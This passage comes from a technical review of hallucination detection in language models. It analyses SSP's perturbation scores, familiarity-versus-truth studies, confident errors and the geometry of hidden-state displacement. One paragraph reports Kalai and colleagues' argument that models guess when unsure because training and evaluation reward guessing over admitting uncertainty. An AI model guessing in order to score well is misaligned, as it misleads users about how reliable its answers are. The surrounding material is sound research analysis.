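which a small network of this type can compute. The truthful answer's encoded vectors are (1, 0) before the noise and (1, 4) after it, with a cosine of 0.24. The false answer's vectors are (1, 0) both times, with a cosine of 1. Both answers satisfy their thresholds, so the loss is zero and the separation is perfect, although the hidden states moved equally far.

The encoder would also work if false answers moved further than truthful ones. If the false state went to (−1, 1.5), its raw displacement would rise to 0.45, more than the truthful state's 0.29, but its encoded displacement would still be zero. The encoder converts the first number, which was there before the perturbation, into a displacement. Real hidden states are less tidy, but ordinary probes can extract some information about truth from them, so an encoder trained on labels could too.

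### SSP without its trained parts

Luo and colleagues ran an ablation study with Llama-3-8B, removing one part of the method at a time to find out how much each contributes. The "static prompt" variant uses the same sentence for every question, "prompt tuning" learns one noise prompt for the whole dataset, and "no written sentence" drops the instruction that makes the language model write a sentence.

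| Version | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TydiQA-GP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SSP | 73.43 | 79.07 | 75.02 | 73.98 | 75.38 |
| No written sentence | 72.20 | 79.95 | 74.21 | 73.44 | 74.95 |
| Prompt tuning | 70.21 | 76.21 | 66.88 | 73.05 | 71.59 |
| Static prompt | 68.81 | 75.49 | 66.75 | 72.67 | 70.93 |
| No encoder | 65.87 | 67.03 | 57.90 | 72.47 | 65.82 |

Removing the encoder does the most damage, lowering the average by 9.6 points and the AUROC on CoQA by 17 points, to 57.90. The written sentence contributes almost nothing, and TriviaQA results were slightly better without it. The static prompt does better than the version with no encoder, so it presumably keeps the encoder. If so, training an encoder to read the hidden states matters more than tailoring the perturbation.

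The version with no encoder comes closest to measuring raw displacement, and all four of its scores are above 50. These scores would support the idea that truthful answers naturally move more only if the prompt generator was also untrained, which the paper does not specify. The most natural reading is that only the encoder is missing, so the loss still trained the generator to move truthful answers further. In that case, the 65.82 would reflect partial training, and the low score on CoQA would mean that even a trained disturbance barely separated the raw states there. If the generator was untrained, the 65.82 would be moderate evidence that truthful answers naturally move more, although the noise sentences would still differ between true and false answers.

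A comparison of distance measures suggests that the larger shift comes from training. Scoring by cosine gave the average of 75.38, while straight-line distance gave 63.83 and Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, gave 57.42. If truthful states moved much further in general, we would expect the other distances to show it too, but the loss shapes only the cosine. This evidence is only suggestive, because the paper does not explain whether the system was retrained for each measure, and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 would make little sense for distances with no upper limit.

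### The experiment with a reversed objective

In an appendix, Luo and colleagues present one experiment as a test of direction. They swap the two thresholds, setting the one for truthful answers to 0.7 and the one for hallucinations to 0.3, which they say encourages the opposite behaviour. The average AUROC fell from 75.38 to 67.57, and on TruthfulQA it fell to 58.02. They conclude that the original direction better fits the underlying nature of truthful and hallucinated answers.

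As the paper defines the loss, training after the swap still pushes the cosines in the same directions but stops much earlier. The truthful loss becomes max(0, cos − 0.7), so a truthful answer with a cosine of 0.8 has a loss of 0.1, and training lowers its cosine. The loss for a hallucination becomes max(0, 0.3 − cos), so a false answer with a cosine of 0.2 also has a loss of 0.1, and training raises its cosine. If every answer had a cosine of 0.5, the loss would be zero, so training would not separate true answers from false ones.

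The experiment is better understood as one more threshold setting. On TriviaQA, Luo and colleagues also report the AUROC for five other pairs of thresholds, and the swapped pair fits at the end of the series:

| Threshold for truthful answers | Threshold for hallucinations | Required gap | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 78.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 78.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 79.07 |
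| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 77.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 74.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 70.93 |

The AUROC changes little while the required gap is 0.4 or more, then falls as the gap shrinks to zero. This looks like the effect of weaker training in the same direction.

A real reversal would exchange the labels, so that the loss trained false answers to move further and true ones to stay still. If that training succeeded, false answers would have the higher displacement, and the AUROC would fall well below 50 with a large displacement still scored as a sign of truth. If flipping the score afterwards brought the AUROC back to about 75, the choice of direction would be a convention. If the reversed training failed or did much worse, that would suggest that the original direction reflects a property of the hidden states. Alternatively, the code may have reversed the loss even though the printed formulas do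 not show it. An AUROC of 67.57 under the original scoring rule would then be strong evidence for Luo and colleagues' view, because truthful answers would have kept moving more despite training that pushed the other way.

### Sensitivity in studies without a trained direction

No published replication of SSP seems to exist. Luo and colleagues posted the preprint on 3 June 2025, and later work on perturbation has mostly used other measurements. Luan and colleagues, for instance, compare their detector in their main table with an ordinary probe, sequence probability and two other confidence measures, but not with SSP. Several studies measure sensitivity without first training a network to make truthful answers react more, but none of them measures how far hidden states move.

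Luo and colleagues describe SSP as the first method to detect hallucinations from sensitivity to input perturbations. However, the control-character test of Kersting and colleagues is older, as is *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (Lee, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a perturbation method as an alternative to detectors that need supervised training. PromptLayer's *Can LLMs Tell Fact from Fiction*, a company's summary of what appears to be an earlier version of that paper, describes a test that alters the subject of a prompt and measures how much the response changes. The response changes more when the model has solid knowledge than when it is fabricating. This is the same direction as in SSP, and the test requires no training. However, the summary gives no figures, and the test measures changes in the model's response rather than its hidden states.

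It also perturbs something different. If the question changes from Balfour's successor to Gladstone's, a model that has learned the order of prime ministers should give a new answer, while one that hasn't may repeat the same famous name. This sensitivity is what we would expect if truthful answers are closely tied to the input, but that tie gives no reason for an irrelevant remark about the seasons to affect an answer the model has learned. If anything, having learned the answer should make the model less sensitive to the remark. The reasoning behind SSP therefore fits a change to the facts in the question much better than it fits the stylistic sentence that SSP adds.

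The keyword experiment of Tong and colleagues fits this distinction, because it removes relevant facts. The model's preference between two candidates changed more for correct answers with each of the five kinds of fact they tested:

| Fact removed from the question | Average change, wrong answers | Average change, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Award received | 0.427 | 0.438 |
| Education | 0.648 | 0.723 |
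| Field | 0.139 | 0.225 |
| Occupation | 0.104 | 0.215 |
| Position held | 0.556 | 0.636 |

The measurement needs no trained detector, and the difference is in the direction Luo and colleagues expect. But the difference is small for most kinds of fact, and the five groups are not independent because a single question can contain several kinds of fact.

Random noise, which carries no facts, gave the opposite result in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*. The paper's detector, EPGS, adds Gaussian noise to the question's embeddings and uses no labels for training. It computes the gradient of the loss on the model's own answer with respect to the parameters of the last layer, giving g without noise and g′ with it. The score is

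S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

A high EPGS score indicates a hallucination. EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, with values from 0.69 to 0.97. It also did best on a subset of questions that the model answered consistently across five samples.

The score multiplies the length of g by 1 − cos(g, g′), so it is not direct evidence against Luo and colleagues. The length of g does not depend on the perturbation, and it tends to be small when the model is confident. Suppose the noise turns the gradients of a true and a false answer equally, so that 1 − cos(g, g′) is 0.2 for both, and the lengths of g are 0.1 and 1 respectively. The scores are then 0.02 and 0.2, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from the lengths. Comparing how much the answers react would require the AUROC of 1 − cos(g, g′) alone, which is not among the paper's main results. Even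 that factor measures how much a gradient turns, which is different from how far a hidden state moves.

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* also used random noise without training, but it recorded only the answers, not the hidden states that produced them.

### A test with random noise and no training

The missing experiment would be simple to run. For each question, a researcher would collect a truthful and a false answer from the same model, since a comparison across questions could reflect differences in their difficulty or familiarity. The researcher would have to choose the perturbation without looking at the answer. It could be one of 50 fixed sentences of equal length, inserted where SSP puts its noise sentence, or random noise of a fixed size added to the question's embeddings. The researcher would then measure 1 minus the cosine similarity of the raw hidden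 states at each layer, average it over many draws of the noise, and compute its AUROC without an encoder or adjustment.

If that AUROC were clearly above 0.5, SSP would be amplifying an existing difference, whereas a value clearly below 0.5 would mean that SSP's training had reversed the natural direction. With 500 truthful and 500 false answers, a score unrelated to truth would have an AUROC between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of tests, so a sample of that size would be large enough to detect even a modest effect.

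Repeating the comparison with true and false answers that have the same P(True) would help. If the difference disappeared, displacement would be another measure of confidence. Using both kinds of perturbation would also separate two senses in which an answer can be closely tied to the input. Noise in the question can damage the facts an answer depends on, while a fixed sentence after the answer leaves them intact. Truthful answers might well shift more than false ones under the noise and less under the added sentence.

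A result near 0.5 would undermine Luo and colleagues' explanation that truthful states are generally more sensitive to their input, because such states would shift more even without a trained prompt. It would not refute the claim that some noise prompt moves truthful answers further, since a search through enough prompts might still find one.

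## The view that stability follows familiarity, not truth

Stability may depend less on whether an answer is true than on how often similar text appeared in the model's training data. Familiar claims are usually true, so a detector that responded only to familiarity would still catch many errors. But it would accept popular falsehoods and reject obscure facts. Researchers have tested the role of familiarity by changing a statement's wording or the text before it, or by comparing well-known subjects with obscure ones.

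### Statements in unfamiliar wording

Haller and colleagues studied the effects of wording on ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of their four datasets, True-False, contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, contain questions, so they joined each question to one correct or incorrect candidate answer. They negated the statements, translated them and put them in Yoda's word order. They also added one to five typos per statement, or a stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.

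They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens of a text. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

If each of four tokens has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If a typo lowers one of those probabilities to 0.01, the perplexity rises to 5.3. OLMo's training data is public, so perplexity could be checked against how often a text's six-token sequences occur in it. Across 12 versions of True-False, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with that frequency.

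For each altered version, they calculated the AUROC of P(True) and of new probes trained on the hidden state of the statement's last token. They then fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity and used its slope to measure robustness. A steep negative slope means true and false statements become harder to separate as the wording becomes less familiar.

With Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements. The slopes were −0.43 for the non-linear probe, −0.46 for the linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). These slopes come from the paper's tables; its main text swaps the values for the two probes. The non-linear probe had a slope of −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on MMLU.

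The decline was no slower on questions that the model could answer. Haller and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on only those questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in an ordinary benchmark run. They kept the wrong options, so there were still false pairs to detect. With the non-linear probe, the slope was −0.67 on this subset and −0.53 on all questions. With P(True), it was −0.67 on the subset and −0.59 on all questions. The slopes may have been slightly steeper on the subset because its AUROC started higher and had further to fall.

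### What perplexity does not explain

The slopes are hard to compare across analyses. The MMLU slope for the 8B model and the non-linear probe is −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. The paper calls the slopes standardized, but in a regression with one predictor a fully standardized slope equals the correlation and cannot go below −1, so the −1.76 must be on a different scale.

Model size also complicates the interpretation of these slopes. With the non-linear probe on True-False, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slope of all ten models, −1.53, but with P(True) its slope was −0.37, flatter than the 8B model's. A larger model may predict damaged text better, so its perplexity may rise less. If it rises half as much, the same loss of AUROC produces a slope twice as steep.

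The two Gemma-3 models seem to be exceptions, with slopes of only −0.07 and −0.17 on True-False with the non-linear probe. With the linear probe, seven of their eight slopes across the four datasets were 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00. This suggests that the AUROC hardly varied, as would happen if the probe never did better than chance.

Perplexity also predicts the damage better for some edits than for others. For typos, punctuation and Yoda's word order, the AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation barely changed perplexity but lowered the AUROC more. Average perplexity may stay low because tokenizers often split French and Spanish words into more pieces, and the later pieces of a word are easy to predict. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' AUROC, but it lowered the AUROC of P(True).

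If familiarity made knowledge robust, topics with low perplexity should also have the flattest slopes. The results for individual MMLU topics, again with Llama 3.1 8B and the non-linear probe, do not show this:

| Topic | Perplexity | Average text length | Original AUROC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 4.99 | 110.8 | 0.77 | −2.25 |
| High school world history | 8.50 | 238.4 | 0.83 | −2.04 |
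| Marketing | 15.44 | 27.3 | 0.91 | −0.79 |
| Sociology | 16.03 | 22.2 | 0.80 | −0.57 |
| Electrical engineering | 19.29 | 18.6 | 0.64 | −0.20 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that more training text on a topic may do little for robustness. But the topics with the steepest slopes also have much longer texts, and separation for electrical engineering was small to begin with, so it could not fall far. The table therefore does not support a benefit from familiarity and is only weak evidence against one.

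### Groups of statements and single answers

Because these results concern groups of statements, they do not show how stable any single answer is. Suppose that true statements lie around 2 on some axis of the hidden states and false ones around 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If typos add 5 to every value, a retrained probe still separates the groups as well as before. If the typos instead move the true statements to around 1.1 and the false ones to around 0.9, each state moves by only 0.9, but the AUROC along that axis falls from almost 1 to about 0.61.

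The same fall would occur if only the true statements moved, or only the false ones. Haller and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with true statements moving more than false ones, less, or equally far. It does show that a detector may need familiar wording to work, whether it uses greater movement as a sign of truth or of falsehood.

Some internal signals seem to be less fragile. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before a model completes a fact about a footballer, film, city or song. The probe predicted whether the model could recall the fact, with a test AUROC of about 0.90 for two Gemma 2 models, and they report that the signal is robust to minor formatting changes. Familiarity with the subject alone would not be enough for this task, because in the 2-billion-parameter model, about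 half of the subjects had at least one fact that the model could recall and one that it could not.

However, the labels make the task easier than detecting false answers. Tamoyan and colleagues count a fact as known if most of its correct tokens rank among the model's top 500 predictions, and as forgotten if most fall in the lowest 30% of the vocabulary. They exclude the facts in between. If the correct director of a film ranks 300th and the model names somebody else, the fact still counts as known. The probe thus predicts whether the model ranks the correct answer high enough to count as known, and the model may still give a false one.

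### Invented statements in the context

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) instead vary the familiarity of the surrounding text. They apply their framework, P-StaT, to 21 models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. They also use statements with no real-world truth value, which are either fictional and probably present in training data, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", or invented and probably absent from it, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

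In the prompting version, the model first judges whether a true statement is true, false or neither. It then judges the same statement again with 100 fictional or invented statements placed before it. The retraction rate is the share of initially accepted true statements that the model stops accepting. If it accepts 80 true statements at first and stops accepting 40 of them after the text is added, the rate is 0.5. The table shows median rates across the models, taken from the July 2026 version.

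| Statements placed before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter pairs typical of real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with letter pairs typical of fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional and true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Invented statements had effects comparable to or larger than those of fictional ones in all three domains, but the difference was clearest for cities and words, where the gap in familiarity was also largest. Dies and colleagues estimated familiarity from the average probability of the names and key terms in each statement. For the base Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fictional statements scored 0.160 and invented ones 0.023 for cities, and 0.031 and 0.004 for words, both roughly sevenfold differences. For medical treatments the scores were 0.060 and 0.031, a twofold difference.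 One would expect this pattern if familiarity drives the effect, but three domains are too few to establish that it does.

A model may retract a statement without having lost the fact. Both "false" and "neither true nor false" count as rejections, and after a hundred statements about nonsense cities a model may lean towards "neither". The conditions ranked in much the same order with 20 or 50 added statements, and when the baseline prompt contained true statements, but these checks do not rule out such a lean. Counting "false" and "neither" retractions separately would help show how much of the effect this lean explains.

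The main comparison also varies the familiarity of the added statements, not of the statements the model judges. Dies and colleagues offer an exploratory analysis of which judged statements models retract. In 15 of the 21 models, the retracted statements included rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine" and "nard". But the researchers had the model Claude Sonnet 4 suggest themes in the retracted statements, and they instructed it to look for patterns such as ambiguity, rarity and familiarity.

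The probing version of P-StaT relabels fictional or invented statements as true in the probe's training data, leaving the statements and their hidden states unchanged. It then checks whether the retrained probe still accepts real true statements or retracts them. Median retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical treatments and 0.08 for words. For cities, the order was reversed, as relabelling fictional statements caused 271 retractions across all models, while relabelling the two kinds of invented statement caused 97 and 112.

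These rates depend heavily on the choice of probe. As a control, Dies and colleagues added random vectors to the true class. For cities, their main probe then retracted about 2% of the statements it had accepted, while a simpler probe based on class averages retracted 40%. The researchers attribute the higher figure to the simpler probe's sensitivity. But both probes used the same hidden states from the same language models, so the method measures how far a probe's boundary moves rather than how far the model's states move.

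Both versions measure stability only on true statements, so the retraction rates would be the same even if models retracted false beliefs just as easily. P-StaT links instability to unfamiliar context, but it cannot show whether true beliefs are more stable than false ones.

### Errors that are confident and repeatable

If stability follows familiarity rather than truth, some false answers should be as stable as true ones. Repeated sampling offers a first check. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1. They collected 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without refusing. The second group shows that a model can get a question wrong every time, but not that it repeats the same error, because ten different wrong answers would also qualify.

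They used these questions to train a classifier on less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models. The classifier then judged single answers to other TriviaQA questions with an accuracy of 70% to 84%, where chance is 50%. In four of the six models, its accuracy rose to between 87% and 97% on questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up medicine, so fabrications about unknown subjects were easier to detect than ordinary factual errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy on those questions was only 43%.

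Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when unsure because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help the score.

Other errors occur on questions that the model can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and five sampled ones. They then asked the same questions after a short preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

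Simhi and colleagues set the certainty threshold for each measure at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still exceeded it. The problem was worse in instruction-tuned models. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's had at least 0.9. Of the three mitigation methods they tried, repeated sampling caught the fewest errors.

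These confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a preamble about two students called Alice and Bob, then compared the lists of questions that produced confident errors in the two settings. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the Jaccard index of the two lists was 27.4%, against 3.6% for random selections of errors. If the lists are equally long, about 43% of the questions on one also appear on the other, compared with 7% by chance.

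These errors are a bigger problem for resampling than for perturbation. Each one replaced a correct answer when the preamble changed, so a detector that reworded the whole prompt might pick up the disagreement. The study also deliberately excludes wrong answers that the model represents as true, which are the most likely to persist however the prompt is reworded.

### Associations that lead to false answers

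*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that come from learned associations. "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may say that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. If the model says that Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, was born in Portland, no strong association supports the answer. The paper's example of a true answer based on the Chicago association is that Obama studied there, but he actually taught there and earned his degrees in New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

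LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B were given 12,293 incomplete statements based on Wikidata facts. Their errors were sorted by how much the output probabilities changed when attention from the subject's name was blocked. An error counted as an associated hallucination if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

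This sorting step is a perturbation test, so its results can be compared with Luo and colleagues' view that truthful answers react more. About 84% of LLaMA's errors reacted less than the average correct answer, which fits that view when the perturbation removes relevant information. The other 16% reacted more, so a strong reaction shows that the answer depends on the subject, but not that it is true. However, the test measures changes in the output rather than the displacement of hidden states.

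Existing detectors based on internal signals largely failed on associated hallucinations. With LLaMA, they separated correct answers from unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93, but from associated ones with only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues then trained models to decline questions that had led to hallucinations and to keep answering those they had answered correctly. The trained models refused in 82% of unassociated cases but only 33% of associated ones.

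Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the researchers selected them for depending strongly on attention to the subject. But other measurements also show this similarity. The vectors for the subject's name were about as long in associated errors as in correct answers, whereas in unassociated errors they were about 5% shorter in layers 10 to 15. Damaging those vectors, or the hidden state of the last token, also affected correct answers and associated errors similarly.

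Cheang and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how familiar each subject was. The table gives LLaMA's results for the least and most popular of three groups.

| Type of answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

Correct answers and associated errors both become much more common as popularity rises. If we count both as answers based on learned associations, about 17% of such answers are false for the least popular subjects (1 in 6) and 21% for the most popular (14 in 66). The first figure is rough because the percentages are rounded. Still, popularity seems to affect whether the model has an association to draw on much more than whether that association produces a correct answer.

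### When familiarity is a good guide to truth

Supporters of stability detectors can reply that familiarity and truth usually coincide. Kersting and colleagues rely on a similar hope about training data. The popularity figures support this reply, since LLaMA was right ten times as often about the most popular subjects as about the least popular. Simhi and colleagues also found that certainty was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones overall, despite the exceptions. It may not matter whether a detector that works on a broad mix of questions responds to truth or to familiarity.

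Popularity alone could produce a respectable AUROC. If a test had equal numbers of questions from the least and most popular groups, a score based only on a question's group would have an AUROC of about 0.79, given the rates in the table. Including the middle group would probably lower it somewhat. Even so, an AUROC in the 0.70s, which several of the detectors achieve, is not enough to show that a method detects truth rather than familiarity.

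A detector's overall AUROC can also hide poor performance on the rarer type of error, because it is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by how common the type is. If a detector scores 0.9 on unassociated errors and 0.6 on associated ones, its overall AUROC on LLaMA's errors, which are 84% unassociated and 16% associated, is 0.85. Among the most popular subjects, where 29% of errors are associated, it is 0.81. On a set of popular misconceptions, where nearly all the errors might be associated, it would approach 0.6.

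### Popular misconceptions and obscure facts

The two explanations make different predictions for only two kinds of answer:

| Answer | If stability follows truth | If stability follows familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and true: Obama was born in Honolulu | Stable | Stable |
| Familiar but false: Obama was born in Chicago | Unstable | Stable |
| Obscure but true: Reggane is in Algeria | Stable | Unstable |
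| Obscure and false: Brenda Johnston was born in Portland | Unstable | Unstable |

For familiar falsehoods, the evidence mostly supports the view that stability follows familiarity. Associated hallucinations look much like correct answers inside the model, and no control character changed ChatGPT's answer of "Gates" for the mayor called Bill. The stable regions that Luan and colleagues propose do not include such answers. But Cheang and colleagues did not test whether associated hallucinations also survive random noise or rewording, so the stability of these hallucinations is still inferred from how the model produces them.

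There is less evidence about obscure facts. Dies and colleagues found rare place names, including Reggane, among the true statements that models retracted, and Simhi and colleagues found many correct answers with low certainty, even on facts the models had learned. A detector that equates stability with truth would flag some of these as errors. This could matter for specialists, who often ask about subjects that rarely appear in training text. Accepting familiar falsehoods as true would affect more people, because popular subjects probably attract more questions.

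To test whether stability reflects more than familiarity, researchers would need to compare equally familiar true and false answers. They could match subjects by page views, wording by perplexity, and answers by how often each name appears near the subject in OLMo's published training data. A stability score that still had an AUROC well above 0.5 on such pairs would be detecting something other than familiarity. The associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues collected would be a good starting point, since existing detectors do poorly on them.

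## How an answer can hold while its hidden state moves

SSP treats a large shift in a hidden state as a sign of truth, whereas CCPS treats an answer's resistance to perturbation as one. These claims are compatible because SSP measures how far the state moves and CCPS measures how the output responds. A state can move far without changing the answer, even though a tiny move is sometimes enough to change it.

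### Distance and direction

Suppose a model's hidden state consists of two numbers, and the model answers "yes" if the first is positive and "no" if it is negative. If the state moves from (4,0) to (4,3), the cosine similarity is 16/(4×5) = 0.8, so the displacement is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The answer stays the same because the first number is still 4. A move from (0.2,5) to (−0.2,5) changes the answer, even though the displacement is only about 0.003. If the first state belongs to a true answer and the second to a false one, the true answer has about 60 times the displacement and is also more stable, so the findings of SSP and CCPS would both be right.

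To put this generally, let u be a vector of length 1 that points straight from the boundary between two answers towards the current answer's side. In the example, u is (1,0). A state h lies at a distance u·h from the boundary, and a move Δ changes that distance by u·Δ. The answer changes only if the move towards the boundary is longer than the distance to it:

−u·Δ > u·h

The state at (4,0) starts 4 away from the boundary and moves parallel to it. The state at (0.2,5) starts 0.2 away and moves 0.4 towards the boundary, so it crosses. With only two candidate tokens, u·h at the last layer is the flip distance in CCPS.

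In a real model, nearly all of a random move runs parallel to the boundary. For example, a last-layer state might have length 100 in 4,096 dimensions and a flip distance of 6. A random push of length 100 turns this state by about 45 degrees, a displacement of 0.29, but typically moves it only about 1.6 towards or away from the boundary. Fewer than one such push in 10,000 would change the answer. A push of length 6.1 straight at the boundary always changes the answer, with a displacement of only about 0.002.

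A small enough displacement cannot change the answer, though a large one may also leave it unchanged. Because the boundary passes through the origin, a state has to turn by at least its angle to the boundary before the answer changes. For (4,0) this angle is 90 degrees, which corresponds to a displacement of 1, so a displacement of 0.2 could not have changed the answer. For (0.2,5) the angle is 2.3 degrees, and a displacement of 0.0008 is enough to change it.

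At a middle layer, the direction that matters depends on all later layers. For a small move, it is the gradient of the final margin with respect to the middle state. Later layers may also absorb part of a larger move, as the activation plateaus show, so a perturbation can move the state far in the middle of the network but only slightly at the end. SSP measures the state in the middle of the network, while CCPS measures it at the end. SSP also adds its noise after the answer, so the noise cannot change the answer.

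The same distinction applies to confidence. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 lowers the logit margin by 1.79 without changing which option the model prefers, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 lowers it by only 0.16 but reverses the preference.

This geometry shows only that the two claims are compatible. It does not explain why truthful states would move further, which SSP relies on. SSP's designers attribute the larger movement to truthful answers being more closely tied to the question.

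### Two sources of information about truth

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SSP, examine that tie in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They begin with an ordinary linear probe, which uses a hidden state from the model's answer to predict whether the answer is a hallucination. The probe could be using either information that attention has carried over from the question or information in the answer itself. The experiments cover 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets of factual questions.

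In the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the words that matter most are "South Carolina" and "capital". The researchers use GPT-4o to find such words, then stop all later tokens from attending to them in every layer up to the one the probe reads. The text of the answer stays the same, but its hidden states change. They call the signal question-anchored if the probe's verdict flips and answer-anchored if it doesn't.

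The probe's estimated probability shifted greatly for question-anchored cases and barely for the others. Part of this contrast follows from the definition of question-anchored cases, since a verdict cannot flip unless the probability crosses the probe's threshold. Blocking random words in the question had much less effect, so losing key information seems to matter more than the disruption itself.

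Two other interventions give the classification a more independent test:

- In token patching, the researchers replace the subject of a question with the subject of another, so that the answer "Columbia" might follow a question about a different place. They use only answers that were originally correct. The probe changed its verdict much more often in question-anchored cases.
- In the answer-only test, they delete the question and run the model on the answer alone. The probe's estimates shifted substantially in question-anchored cases and stayed nearly the same in answer-anchored ones.

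All three interventions remove or corrupt the question, so their agreement is unsurprising. They show that some verdicts depend on the question more than others, but a gradual range from weak to strong dependence would produce the same results. A preliminary analysis provides better evidence for two distinct groups. Luo, Peng and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to that weight, to estimate how much that attention link contributes to the verdict. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the distribution of these values for links from the question had two peaks, one near zero.

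Question-anchored signals were more common for well-known facts, and answer-anchored signals were more common for obscure ones. The model's answers were more accurate when the signals were question-anchored, and on PopQA those answers concerned more popular entities. The researchers suggest that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its hidden states reflect patterns in the answer instead, but the researchers do not identify those patterns.

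This result supports the idea that correct answers depend more on the question, but a probe that tends to reject answers when it lacks information from the question could also produce it. Suppose half of all answers are correct, the probe classifies 80% of both correct and incorrect answers accurately, and it rejects every answer once that information is removed. All the answers it originally accepted would then count as question-anchored, and 80% of them would be correct, while all those it originally rejected would count as answer-anchored, and only 20% would be correct. Answers about popular subjects would also be question-anchored more often, because models know more about those subjects. The patching result would fit this explanation too, since a probe that already rejects a correct answer would be expected to keep rejecting it when the question no longer fits. Comparing only answers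 that the probe originally accepted would rule this explanation out.

The researchers' detectors provide some evidence against it. One trains a separate probe for each of the two kinds of signal and weights them using a third probe, which predicts the kind that applies from the undisturbed state. The other adjusts how strongly the answer attends to the question. The table shows AUROC in percent for Llama-3-8B.

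| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary probe | 88.71 | 77.58 | 82.23 | 70.20 |
| Two ordinary probes, combined | 89.11 | 78.73 | 84.57 | 71.21 |
| Two specialised probes | 92.11 | 81.18 | 85.45 | 74.64 |
| Adjusted attention | 94.01 | 83.13 | 87.81 | 79.10 |

The specialised probes gain 3.7 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the two ordinary ones. The labels probably contain information beyond the ordinary probe's output, since labels that only repeated that output would be unlikely to improve on it.

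However, an answer can depend on the question and still be false. The associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied, such as Obama's birth in Chicago, also depend heavily on the subject's name. The knockout also measures movement only along the direction that the probe reads. A state could change greatly in every other direction without affecting the result, so the study does not show whether the states behind correct answers have larger displacements.

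### HIDE and the length of the answer

In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) measure the dependence between question and answer without perturbing anything. They propose that a hallucination occurs when the model's representation of its output becomes statistically independent of its representation of the input. Their detector, HIDE, needs no training and uses only one answer. It selects up to 20 key tokens from the input and the same number from the output, takes their hidden states at a middle layer, and calculates a dependence score. A low score counts as a sign of hallucination.

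The score is an adapted version of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which checks whether pairs of samples that are similar in one variable are also similar in the other. HIDE measures the similarity of two states x and x′ by exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 with distance. The constant γ sets how fast it falls. Let K be the table of similarities among the n input tokens and L the table for the n output tokens, both with zeros on the diagonal. The score is

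(1/n²) × [tr(KL) + (sum of K)(sum of L)/n² − (2/n)(sum of KL)]

where tr(KL) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product KL, and the other sums run over all entries.

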